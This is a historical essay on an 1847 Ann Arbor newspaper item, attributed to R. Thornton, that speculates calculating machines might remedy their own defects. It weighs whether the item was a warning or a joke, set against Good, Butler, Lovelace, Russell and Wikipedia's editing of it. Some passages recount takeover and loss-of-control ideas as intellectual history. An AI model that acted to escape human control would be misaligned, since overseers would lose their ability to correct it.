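# R. Thornton's 1847 remark that calculating machines might remedy their own defects

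## What was printed in 1847: the paper, the passage and the machine

In 1847 a religious newspaper in Ann Arbor, Michigan, printed an item of fewer than two hundred words about a machine that did arithmetic. The item opens with mockery, then repeats another editor's report of a demonstration, and ends with speculation about whether improved machines might fix their own faults and then produce ideas no human could grasp. The newspaper's editor was R. Thornton, and since about 2011 people online have quoted the last sentence under his name as an early warning about artificial intelligence.

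### The paper and its editor

The paper belonged to the Universalists, a Christian denomination named for its central doctrine that God will eventually save every soul. According to the guide to St. Lawrence University's *Universalism Collection*, the organised movement in America began in the middle of the eighteenth century and owed most of its early growth to John Murray, a preacher who came from England in 1770. Universalists believed that a loving God could not choose some people for salvation and doom the rest, and that punishment after death was temporary and purified the soul. Orthodox Christians fought the doctrine because they expected it to lead to immorality.

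Thornton's paper began in Jackson, a town some way west of Ann Arbor. In *That Vile Invective* (1976), a history of the Jackson County press, Wyatt describes a rough young settlement that by the early 1840s was the end of a major railway line, where political and religious groups held rallies. The town's first printer, in 1837, could print about a hundred copies an hour, one page at a time, with a boy to help him. Even in 1858 the *American Citizen*, one of the two most important papers in the county, had an average circulation of only 1,049. No figure survives for Thornton's paper, but these give an idea of the scale on which a Michigan editor worked.

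Library records give the paper different names. Harvard Divinity School Library's list *Pre-1900 Universalist Journals* calls it the *Primitive Expounder*, Ann Arbor, 1843–48. A German catalogue of theological literature calls it *Expounder of primitive christianity*, but the entry covers only issues 5 to 26 of the fifth volume, all dated 1848. *Some Michigan vital records, arranged by counties* (2004), an online genealogical database built on a 1990 compilation, uses the second name, shortened to "Expounder", for the whole run in Jackson and Ann Arbor from 1843 to 1848. It draws on the paper as a source and describes it as an organ of the Universalist Church.

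The simplest explanation for these differences is that the paper changed its title between the fourth volume and the fifth. Cataloguers tend to use one name for a whole run, so the Harvard list and the genealogists' database are not much of a guide to the title in a particular year. The German entry is for a specific volume, but a later one than volume 4, where the item is cited as appearing on page 281. The transcription through which the item became known also gives the source as the *Primitive Expounder*. That was probably the paper's name in 1847, although only the title page of volume 4 could settle it.

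Much less is known about Thornton. His initial, surname and editorship are certain. He was quite likely a minister, but this is an inference from the fact that ministers ran many of the Universalist papers on Harvard's list (Dolphus Skinner's in Utica, Adin Ballou's in Milford, Massachusetts). This item is his only known writing on machinery, if he wrote it.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

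The only full text in circulation is a transcription a reader posted online in 2011. It keeps the old spellings "supercede" and "substraction", which suggests a fairly careful copy, but the quotation marks are muddled, which makes it harder to tell who says what.

Whoever put the item together opens with the exclamation "A Thinking Machine!", which may have served as a headline, and then announces that we can now "have our thinking done for us by machinery". Nobody has been quoted yet, and the tone is hard to read as anything but mocking.

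The writer then quotes the editor of the *Common School Advocate*. The paper supported common schools, the publicly supported elementary schools that American reformers of the period were trying to spread and improve. More than one paper in the western states used the title in the 1830s and 1840s, and the item contains neither a town nor an editor's name, so it is unclear which paper this was.

The *Advocate*'s editor tells his story in the first person plural. A few days earlier, on the way to Cincinnati, he had stopped for the night at a place where "a gentleman from the city" was showing a machine. The gentleman said its purpose was "to supercede the necessity and labor of thinking". The talk of replacing thought therefore comes from a salesman, and the editor reports it without endorsing it. The machine came with recommendations from "men too in high places", and the "too" seems to express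 the editor's skepticism.

The editor is more direct about what the machine did. He states as fact that it gave correct results in addition, subtraction, multiplication and division when someone turned the machinery, and he had presumably watched this happen. For anything harder he relies on the salesman, and the quotation ends with the report that the salesman "assured us" the machine was just as useful in "fractions and the higher mathematics".

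The next sentence begins "The Editor thinks", so the first writer is speaking again, now summarising the *Advocate* editor's opinion. The editor thought that a pupil with such a machine could turn a crank and get the answer "without the fatigue of mental application", and that machines of this kind would do schools "incalculable injury". The crank appears only in this summary; in the quoted report the operator turns "the machinery". The summary also shifts ungrammatically from "such machines" to "its introduction into schools", as might happen if someone were condensing a longer complaint into one sentence.

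His practical worry was that children would never learn to reckon, but not every teacher shared it. In a testimonial of October 1848, the Rev. Thomas Dixon, who taught mathematics in Liverpool, recommended Palmer's Computing Scale, a disc-shaped American slide rule, because it could help to "impress the rules of arithmetic upon the minds of the young". Sellers of such devices collected letters like his, and the recommendations that the *Advocate*'s editor mentions were probably of the same sort.

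The item ends with the sentence that made it famous. The writer imagines calculating machines "brought to greater perfection" and asks who can be sure that they will never "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and go on to produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". "Ken" is an old word for the range of what someone can know.

In the 1847 sentence, people improve the machines first. At some point the machines take over this work and figure out for themselves how to remove the defects that remain, and then they produce superhuman ideas. The phrase about perfection was ordinary engineering language. *The Calculating Engine*, an article in the *Edinburgh Review* of July 1834, uses it in defending the English mathematician Charles Babbage against impatience over his unfinished calculating machine. (Project Gutenberg files the article under Babbage's name, but the science writer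 Dionysius Lardner wrote it.) Lardner reminded his readers that James Watt's improvements to the steam engine alone had taken twenty years and £50,000.

### Who wrote the last sentence

Most of the internal evidence suggests that the closing sentence came from the paper, not from the *Advocate*'s editor. His own words end at "the higher mathematics", and after that someone else reports his opinions and calls him "the Editor". The closing sentence begins with "But" and moves from his worry about schoolchildren to an unrelated idea. It also returns to the exclamatory style of the opening, including the exclamation mark, and repeats the word "thinking" from the first line.

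There is some evidence that the idea came from the *Advocate*. In the transcription, a comma rather than a full stop stands between "incalculable injury" and "But who knows". The speculation could therefore still be part of what "the Editor thinks", in which case the Universalist paper only condensed it. The capital B counts against this reading, as does the direct question, which fits badly after "thinks that". But punctuation in an online transcription is weak evidence for either view, and an original copy of the *Advocate* would be worth more than all of these arguments together. Finding the remark about self-repairing machines there would settle the question.

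Even if the compiler wrote the sentence, the compiler may not have been Thornton. The transcription includes no signature. An assistant or a contributor could have written the item, or it could have been copied whole from another paper. American editors of the time filled their columns with pieces clipped from one another's papers, often without naming the source, and the Post Office carried their exchange copies free of charge. The wording therefore doesn't show whether a Michigan editor had read the *Advocate* or had only clipped another paper's paragraph about it.

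One plausible source to clip from was the *Star in the West*, another Universalist paper on Harvard's list, which was published in Cincinnati in 1847. It could easily have printed a story about a machine on the Cincinnati road, though no such printing is known.

Copying could also introduce changes. The bookseller Ptak traced an American journal's note on Babbage's calculating machine to a book. The journal had copied it almost word for word but changed "almost perfected" to "invented", although Babbage had not finished building the machine. The text could have changed in the same way between the *Advocate* and Ann Arbor, and a change would be hardest to detect in the summary of the editor's opinion.

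Calling the remark Thornton's is reasonable shorthand because he was responsible for what his paper printed, but saying that he had the idea first is a guess.

### What the machine could have been

By 1847, a machine that could perform all four operations of arithmetic had existed for a generation. Thomas de Colmar, a Frenchman, patented this machine, the arithmometer, in 1820. In the developed version, the user sets a number on a row of sliders and turns a crank. Each turn rotates a set of metal drums with teeth of different lengths, and the position of each slider determines how many teeth catch the counting wheel above it. A slider set to 3 moves its wheel on by three. One turn adds the entire number to a running total, and a further mechanism carries the tens.

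The machine multiplies by repeated addition, and shifting the carriage that holds the total reduces the number of turns needed. To multiply 921 by 328, the user sets 921 and turns the crank eight times, which gives 7,368. The user then shifts the carriage one place to the right, so that each turn counts for ten, and two turns bring the total to 25,788. After another shift, three turns complete the product, 302,088. Division reverses the process, using repeated subtraction. The user has to set the numbers, shift the carriage and stop at the right moment, but the machine does the arithmetic.

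The gentleman at the inn is very unlikely to have had an arithmometer. De Colmar built none between 1822 and 1844. When he showed the machine again in Paris in 1844, he received only an honourable mention, and regular production did not begin until 1851. Other working machines of the period were just as rare. In England, Thomas Fowler had made a movable frame of rods to help divide sums of money among the parishes of Devon. De Morgan reported on it to the Royal Society in *Description of a calculating machine, invented by Mr Thomas Fowler* (1840), but the Society printed only an abstract.

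American patents suggest a simpler machine. Only two entries in Sebastian's (2005) list of United States calculator patents are earlier than the item. Hatfield's, of May 1844, was for calculating interest, and Van Der Veer's, of 14 July 1846, is titled "Teaching arithmetic". Both machines were drums with tables printed on them. Van Der Veer's had a sleeve around the drum with a slot through which the user read the result.

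Van Der Veer's device fits the story fairly well. The date is right, and a patent for teaching arithmetic would explain why an education editor took an interest and why he thought at once of schools. A user would work the device by turning it. A printed table can hold sums, differences, products, quotients and fractions equally well, so the salesman could easily have given his assurances. But no document connects Van Der Veer with Cincinnati or with the *Advocate*, and the man at the inn could have been selling an unpatented device, an imported one or one under an older patent. Sebastian's list is still useful for checking whether the machine could have been something more advanced. The first entry that he describes as multiplying and dividing by successive addition and subtraction is Grant's, from July 1872, 25 years after the demonstration.

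If the machine was a drum of tables, it did not calculate. Somebody had worked out and printed every answer beforehand, and turning the drum was a quicker way to find the right one than looking it up in a book. A spectator who saw only correct answers appearing in a slot might not have known that the machine wasn't calculating them.

### How people talked about machines and thought

The salesman's pitch was common. The website Rechenmaschinen Illustrated reproduces an old notice, apparently for a device by Hayyim Selig Slonimski, an inventor active in the 1840s, which promised that anyone who knew the digits could calculate with it "easily, fast, and without need to think". The note that Ptak traced lists Babbage's machine among "inventions for saving mental labour". These claims are about sparing the user some thinking, and it does not follow that the machine does any.

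Other writers credited the machinery itself with thought, or liked to sound as if they did. In 1834 Lardner wrote of throwing "the powers of thought into wheel-work". In January 1857 the *Gentleman's Magazine* went further and called de Colmar's arithmometer "matter which thinks, reflects, reasons, calculates". So a newspaper could headline a story about arithmetic "a thinking machine" without startling anyone. Within a few lines, the 1847 item moves from a salesman offering to save people the trouble of thinking to machines thinking of a plan.

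Another machine on public view in these years produced something closer to ideas. In 1845 John Clark, an inventor from Somerset, exhibited his Eureka at the Egyptian Hall in London, where visitors paid a shilling to watch it compose Latin verse. Turning drums controlled how far lettered strips could drop, and after about a minute the letters in a row of windows spelled out a line of six words. Every combination scanned as a hexameter and made grammatical sense because Clark had chosen words of the same part of speech and metrical shape for each position in the line. He compared the machine to a kaleidoscope. It could make some 26 million different lines, nearly all of which nobody had ever read, including Clark, but they all followed rules he had built in.

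Ada Lovelace, the English mathematician, had drawn the general conclusion in 1843, in the long notes she published with her translation of Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine. The engine was Babbage's design for a general-purpose calculating machine. It was to take its instructions from punched cards, as Cambridge University Press notes in its reissue of contemporary papers on his engines, but Babbage never built it. Lovelace thought that such an engine might even compose music, if someone could first express the relations between notes in suitable form. But she warned her readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything", though it could carry out whatever people knew how to order it to perform.

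In the closing sentence of the 1847 item, Thornton imagines a calculating machine producing a plan to remedy its own defects, without a person having given it one. Lovelace had denied this ability even to the far more complex machine she was describing. Thornton was not replying to her. Her notes had appeared in London in *Scientific Memoirs*, a specialist journal, and there is no sign that anyone at the paper in Ann Arbor had read them.

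## The case for reading it as an early warning about AI

The largest claim for the 1847 passage comes from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on controlling advanced AI, Russell calls it "perhaps the first speculation concerning existential risk from computing devices". An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future.

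Russell also quotes a line, missing from the online transcription, in which the writer remarks that the mind "outruns itself" because people who have built machines to think for them no longer need it. If the line comes from the same item, the transcription is incomplete and the original was gloomier than most online readers know. The idea that people might make their own minds unnecessary is also the closest any version of the text comes to describing a harm. I. J. Good, the British mathematician who coined the term "intelligence explosion", raised a similar worry in the 1960s when he wrote that the human race might become redundant. But a redundant species can still survive and live comfortably, so redundancy alone is not an existential risk.

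### The three steps beside Good's argument

In his closing sentence, Thornton suggests that people might improve the machines, which might then fix their own defects and go on to produce superhuman ideas. I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, argued for something similar twice, and his earlier version is the closer match.

Good made a similar argument in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a paper based on a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. If people built a good enough machine, perhaps at a cost of $100 million, they could put it to work designing a better one. Good thought an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point, with machines taking over all the problems of science and technology and nobody needing to work. His argument follows all the steps of the 1847 remark in the same order. The main difference is that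 Good's machine designs a successor, while the 1847 machines mend themselves.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good turned the argument into a short deduction. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good's machine is superior by definition before it improves anything, whereas the 1847 machines start out as faulty calculators and become superior only after their repairs.

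Good considered a machine that changes itself. He recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

The remark resembles warnings about AI closely enough to take seriously. Thornton saw that machines might take over the work of improving machines and then go further than their makers could, whereas someone extrapolating from the calculators of 1847 would ordinarily have predicted bigger numbers and faster sums. Lovelace, who knew far more about calculating engines, had denied that they had the originality such self-improvement would require.

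Thornton gives no reason why machines that had remedied their own defects should go on to produce ideas. The 1847 sentence links the two steps only with the words "and then". A calculator without defects would be very reliable, but reliability alone wouldn't give it ideas. Good does give a reason, because he treats designing machines as an intellectual activity, so a machine with a better intellect will also be a better designer. The phrase "all their own defects" also suggests a task that ends once everything is fixed, whereas Good's machines design better machines, which then design better ones again.

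Repetition is what would make the process an explosion. Suppose a machine's first redesign makes it 10 points better in ability. If every later redesign adds another 10, its ability grows without limit, but if each adds half as much as the one before, the gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on never total more than 20. Russell raises this possibility against Good, arguing that with diminishing returns the process could peter out and that there is no obvious way to prove it won't. The 1847 writer describes only one round of repair and doesn't address whether the gains would continue.

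Good also saw that a machine would have difficulty recognising an improvement, a problem the 1847 writer skips. In the 1959 paper he imagined an automaton that sorts its experiences into classes. If it could detect when it had found a better way to sort them, it could reward itself and so improve without anyone's help. When the experiences are points that fall into clusters, a formula can measure how well a method separates them. A machine that remedied its own defects would need such a measure for more general kinds of experience, which Good admitted is hard to find.

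Good wrote in 1959 that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He expected a very short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with general-purpose computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. In 1965 he added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

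The 1847 item has nothing like this. Its machines do nothing to anybody, and the writer closes without asking readers to do anything. Someone defending the warning reading could reply that the item implies a loss of control, since people can hardly supervise a machine whose ideas are "beyond the ken of mortal mind". That is a fair inference, and Good's proviso rests on much the same thought, that people would need the machine's own help to control it. But the 1847 writer didn't draw that inference or mention the danger, as someone giving a warning usually would.

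### Butler's letter of 1863

Samuel Butler, a young English writer living in New Zealand, predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He made the prediction in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published under the name "Cellarius" in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler had been reading *The Origin of Species*, and he treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He wrote that they were developing much faster than animals or plants, with usefulness to people taking the place of natural selection. Every day people were giving them more of the "self-regulating, self-acting power" that he thought would be to machines what intellect had been to humans.

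Butler expected the machines to be kind masters, because they would still depend on people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He still called for "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine and return to the primeval condition of the race. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he took the objection as proof that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

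In Butler, machines supplant people, people lose control, and the author proposes a drastic remedy, all of which are missing from the 1847 item. But Butler's machines don't improve themselves, and human "physicians" attend to them when they are out of order. He writes that producing new machines will always remain in human hands, though a few lines later he allows that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs of their own. The 1847 item is closer than Butler to Good on how machines would come to surpass people, but Butler is much closer to Good on what would happen to people afterwards.

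Butler's 1863 letter is playful. He remarks that people would like nothing more than to see "a fertile union between two steam engines", and regrets that the days of mechanical courtship seem remote. He also hadn't settled on his view. Two years later, as Taylor and Dorin recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), he published another letter in the same newspaper that treated machines as extensions of the human body and a good influence on human evolution. Historians of AI risk still count the 1863 letter as a warning, so a playful manner doesn't by itself disqualify Thornton's 1847 sentence. But Butler's letter, unlike Thornton's sentence, also makes an argument several pages long.

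Butler also developed the theme in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), which Turing cited in a 1951 lecture when he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Thornton's 1847 speculation may have been the first such warning, but nobody is known to have built on it, and Russell, who quotes Turing's lecture, concedes that it "remained in obscurity".

### Whether it came first

Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a potential catastrophe, begins with Butler's letter and doesn't include Thornton. Muehlhauser posted it on the discussion site LessWrong only seven months after the transcription of the 1847 item appeared there. The omission would count against reading Thornton's remark as a warning if Muehlhauser had considered and rejected it, but there is no sign that he did. He called the timeline incomplete and left out ideas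 that concerned only the possibility of AI, such as Turing's 1950 paper, so he could have left out Thornton's remark even if he knew of it.

He wasn't strict about the rule, though. One entry, labeled a precursor to the intelligence explosion, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that build other automata. Von Neumann argued in 1948 and 1949 that below a certain level of complexity, an automaton can only produce simpler ones. Above that level, each automaton could produce others more complex and more capable than itself, and the process could become "explosive". The quoted passages don't mention any danger. If they belong in the timeline, there is a good case for adding Thornton's sentence, written a century earlier, about machines that remedy their own defects. It would be a much thinner entry, because it lacks von Neumann's idea of repeated improvement and his account of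 when it would start.

Taylor and Dorin's history covers a different subject, machines that reproduce and evolve. They date discussion of these to the 1860s and begin their survey with Butler, but first they quote Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator finds that the sight of "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester prompts "curious, and even awful, speculation". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of their later book on the subject, describes growing anxiety in the 1840s about where machine reproduction might lead. So the Ann Arbor item appeared when at least one related idea was already in popular fiction.

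The idea of machines that reproduce themselves was also much older. Another chapter, *Animals and Machines*, traces it to Thomas Doolittle, an English clergyman who alluded to self-reproduction in 1673 while comparing the world to a watch that must have had a maker. William Paley imagined a watch that reproduces itself in *Natural Theology* (1802), which Thornton, as the editor of a religious paper, may well have known. Taylor has since added John Adolphus Etzler to the early figures, and more names may turn up.

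A watch that makes another watch hasn't improved anything, so none of these writers quite anticipated the 1847 sentence. This supports only a narrow claim of priority, that the item may be the earliest known suggestion that calculating machines could improve themselves and then think beyond human understanding. Even that claim is tentative, because Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and nobody has systematically checked the thousands of short paragraphs that newspapers of the time copied from one another. Absence from a modern list proves very little either way, since MIT Technology Review's 2017 timeline, *Fearsome Machines*, includes Lovelace but leaves out Butler as well as Thornton.

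### What an old prediction is evidence for

In August 2011, when the transcription appeared on LessWrong, one commenter called it "a bit freaky" and argued that if someone had predicted the technological singularity (a supposed point after which people can no longer foresee or control machine-driven change) 150 years earlier, current predictions that it was imminent were probably far off. Someone replied that an idea that fails to come true in ten years may still come true in 170. The Wright brothers were right to expect a flying machine to work, even though people who expected the same 400 years ago were wrong.

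The commenter's inference requires a failed forecast, and the 1847 remark isn't one. The writer gave no date and only asked who could be sure it would never happen. An editor in 1847 could have written the same sentence whether such machines were 180 or 500 years away, so it is almost no evidence for either. Good's 1959 paper would have been a better example. He guessed that developing "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. That forecast did fail, but its failure counts against later forecasts only if they rest on the same kind of evidence.

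More interestingly, the commenter also suggested that talk of machine intelligence in 2011 may have been the same mistake as calling a calculator a thinking machine. We laugh at that description because we know that arithmetic is a long way from thought, although thought could in principle be built from it. The argument holds only if the machines of the day are about as far from intelligence as the crank calculator was, so it weakens as they improve.

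The reply is correct that early failure doesn't rule out later success, but showing that success is near would require identifying something that has changed. The Wrights, for example, had a light petrol engine and their own wind-tunnel measurements, which earlier experimenters lacked. Without a difference of that kind, one could defend perpetual motion the same way, since people also pursued it for centuries.

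One such difference for AI would be that machines help build their successors. AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them, though people still direct and check a good deal of that work.

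## The case for reading it as a joke, and what later quotations cut

The 1847 sentence was the last line of a newspaper item that opens by making fun of a salesman, and there is a good case that the writer was still joking at the end. Anyone who sets the sentence beside Good's argument is treating it as a serious thought about the future.

### The signs of humour

"Yes, we can now have our thinking done for us by machinery!" can hardly be sincere. The only opinion the writer goes on to report is that of the editor of the *Common School Advocate*, who thinks the machines would do great harm. The "Yes" and the "now" sound like an advertisement, so the writer is probably imitating the sales pitch that comes next.

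The closing sentence takes that pitch a step further. The *Advocate*'s editor vouched for basic arithmetic, the salesman added higher mathematics and an end to the labour of thinking, and the writer adds machines that mend themselves and have ideas no human could follow. Only the claim about basic arithmetic has any evidence behind it. Agreeing with a boast and then outdoing it is an old way of mocking the person who made it.

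The verb "grind out" also suggests a joke. A pupil with the machine could turn a crank and "grind out the solution of a problem", and the perfected machines would "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". The verb brings to mind a coffee mill, which makes the grandest phrase in the item ridiculous. A writer who wanted readers to feel awe or fear would probably have chosen a different one. "Incalculable injury" may also be a pun, since a calculating machine would be causing the injury, but it was a stock phrase and the pun could be accidental.

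"Who knows" doesn't show how likely the writer thought it was that machines would remedy their own defects. It implies only that nobody could rule this out, which was true in 1847, and the writer could have used it whether they put the chance at one in two or one in a billion. People often end a story with "who knows" when they don't expect anyone to pursue the thought.

The "But" before "who knows" follows the writer's report that the machines would injure schools. "But" normally introduces a contrast, so the last line can be read as a mock consolation, in which the machines may ruin the children's arithmetic but perhaps will make up for it by thinking better than any of us. If the writer had meant superhuman machines as a further danger, "and" or "worse still" would have been more natural.

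The only harm mentioned in the item is to pupils, who would get their answers "without the fatigue of mental application". This worry reads as earnest, and it closely resembles today's worry that pupils will learn less if they let AI do their schoolwork.

Some of the evidence for a joke is weaker than it looks. Newspapers of the time used exclamation marks freely, and an exclamation mark can express alarm as easily as amusement. The mockery at the start is aimed at a man who sells a crank-turned calculator as a substitute for thought, and someone can laugh at him and still feel uneasy about what better machines might do. "Grind out" and "But" are stronger evidence because they are in the closing sentence.

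Russell quotes a line about the mind that "outruns itself", which the online transcription lacks. The line fits either reading. It is gloomy if meant seriously, but a humorist would also have liked its paradox of a mind so clever that it makes itself unnecessary.

### What survives if it was a joke

Even if the writer was joking, the remark is still an early description of self-improvement by machines, printed in 1847. To get the joke, readers had to picture a calculating machine that works out what is wrong with it, finds a remedy and ends up with better ideas than people have.

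A joke is poor evidence that its writer expected the thing to happen, and it may be evidence of the opposite. Perhaps the writer chose superhuman calculators because they were the silliest outcome a calculator could lead to. In that case the remark shows how far-fetched the idea seemed in 1847, which is the opposite of what people who cite it as a forecast take it to show. But a writer who half believed the idea could have made the same joke, and we can't tell from the wording which it was.

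A warning about machines also fails as a reading, because the closing joke contains no call for caution. The item might still be a serious warning in satirical form, but about laziness and gullibility. Its targets would be people who are glad to let a machine think for them, and perhaps the "men too in high places" who recommended it. That warning would be just as sound if no machine ever improved itself.

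### The quotation on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's article on the technological singularity once said that Thornton wrote the passage "more than half in jest", according to a copy that a user saved in about 2011. The phrase is a modern contributor's judgement of his tone, so it is good evidence of how Wikipedia presented the passage at the time but no evidence of what Thornton meant.

The phrase "more than half in jest" is missing from the copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* in a web archive at the University of North Texas. The copy is stamped 12 September 2014, but the text seems to be older. It cites papers from a 2012 conference, mentions a prize for that year, and still refers to the Singularity Institute, a research group that changed its name in early 2013. So somebody probably removed the phrase between about 2011 and early 2013.

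There may have been a good reason for this, since Wikipedia expects contributors to find published sources for their interpretations, and it would have been hard to find one for the tone of an obscure newspaper item.

The paper's title changed as well, from the *Primitive Expounder* to *The Expounder of Primitive Christianity*, which was probably its name only from 1848. The archived version has a footnote that gives the volume and page and expands the editor's initial to "Richard". That may be right, but the footnote gives no source for the name.

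Without the jest, nothing around the passage would make a reader suspect a joke. The passage immediately follows a paragraph on Friedrich Engels, who thought that science advances in proportion to the knowledge each generation inherits, and immediately precedes Turing's 1951 remark that we should expect machines to take control.

By late 2026, the article's history of the idea no longer mentioned Thornton. It began with Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, followed by a 1932 science fiction story and then von Neumann. The passages on Engels and on Turing's 1951 remark were also gone, so this looks more like general trimming than a decision about Thornton.

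### What the cut changes

In both old versions of the article, the quotation starts with an ellipsis and the words "such machines, by which the scholar may". The full transcription has "The Editor thinks that" just before these words. Leaving this out makes the opinion of the *Advocate*'s editor look like Thornton's own.

Shortening the quotation changes how its last sentence reads. In the newspaper, the *Advocate*'s editor worries about arithmetic lessons in schools, and then, most likely, another man adds a joke. In the shortened version, one worried man predicts incalculable injury and then wonders whether the machines will outgrow us, so the last sentence sounds like a second, larger fear. Much of the impression that Thornton was alarmed comes from the shortened version.

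The ellipsis also replaces nearly two-thirds of the item, including the mock delight, the overnight stop and the salesman with his recommendations, so readers of the shortened version see the punchline without its setup. Apart from the exclamation mark, the only comic touch left is the repeated "grind out", which is easy to miss when nothing else suggests humour.

In place of the missing story, Wikipedia's contributors explained that Thornton "wrote about the recent invention of a four function mechanical calculator". They may have inferred this from the *Advocate* editor's statement that the gentleman was "introducing" a machine. But de Colmar's patent was already 27 years old in 1847, and *Making the arithmometer count* points out that his machine was not the first to do all four operations.

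The mistake makes Thornton look like a forecaster responding to a technical breakthrough. But whoever compiled the item was responding to another editor's story about a salesman, and had probably never seen the machine.

The shortened version also makes the authorship look more certain than it is. The transcription posted in 2011 credits the passage to the *Primitive Expounder* and doesn't mention Thornton. In Wikipedia's version, Thornton "wrote" it. A reader who sees only the shortened passage can't tell that it contains another man's opinion or that the author of the rest is uncertain.

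Wikipedia's contributors could easily have fixed most of this by restoring "The Editor thinks that", to separate the two opinions, and adding a sentence to explain that the paper was commenting on a report about a salesman.

### Who has quoted it since

Few later works quote the passage. An early one is *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (April 2012) by Nikola Danaylov, who runs a blog about the singularity. It lists Thornton first, ahead of Butler, Turing and von Neumann.

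Danaylov almost certainly took the passage from Wikipedia. His introduction has the same words about "the recent invention of a four function mechanical calculator", and his quotation starts at the same place. A long sentence in his entry on the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky also matches one in the Wikipedia article almost word for word. He uses the paper's older title but doesn't mention a jest. Either Wikipedia's contributors had already removed the phrase by then, or Danaylov left it out himself. His page was last revised in July 2024, so its wording may differ from what he published in 2012.

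Danaylov's list also presents the passage as the earliest definition of the singularity, although the 1847 writer only asked a question about calculating machines. Danaylov prefers the definition by Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the term.

Russell's *Human Compatible*, the most prominent work to quote the item, includes the "outruns itself" line, which is missing from Wikipedia's version, so Russell or someone he relied on must have found it in another text. If the line came from the original page, a scan or copy of it would show how the line fits with the rest and might settle some of the questions about tone.

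Histories of the subject mostly leave Thornton out. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, a reference article on the Alignment Forum, pedrochaves credits Butler with the first recorded thoughts about machine intelligence as a risk to humanity. The article summarizes Muehlhauser's series, which includes the timeline that starts with Butler, so it isn't a separate judgment on Thornton. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter on the history of AI existential safety, cites Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and Butler's letter as early literary expressions of the fear that human creations would turn on their makers.
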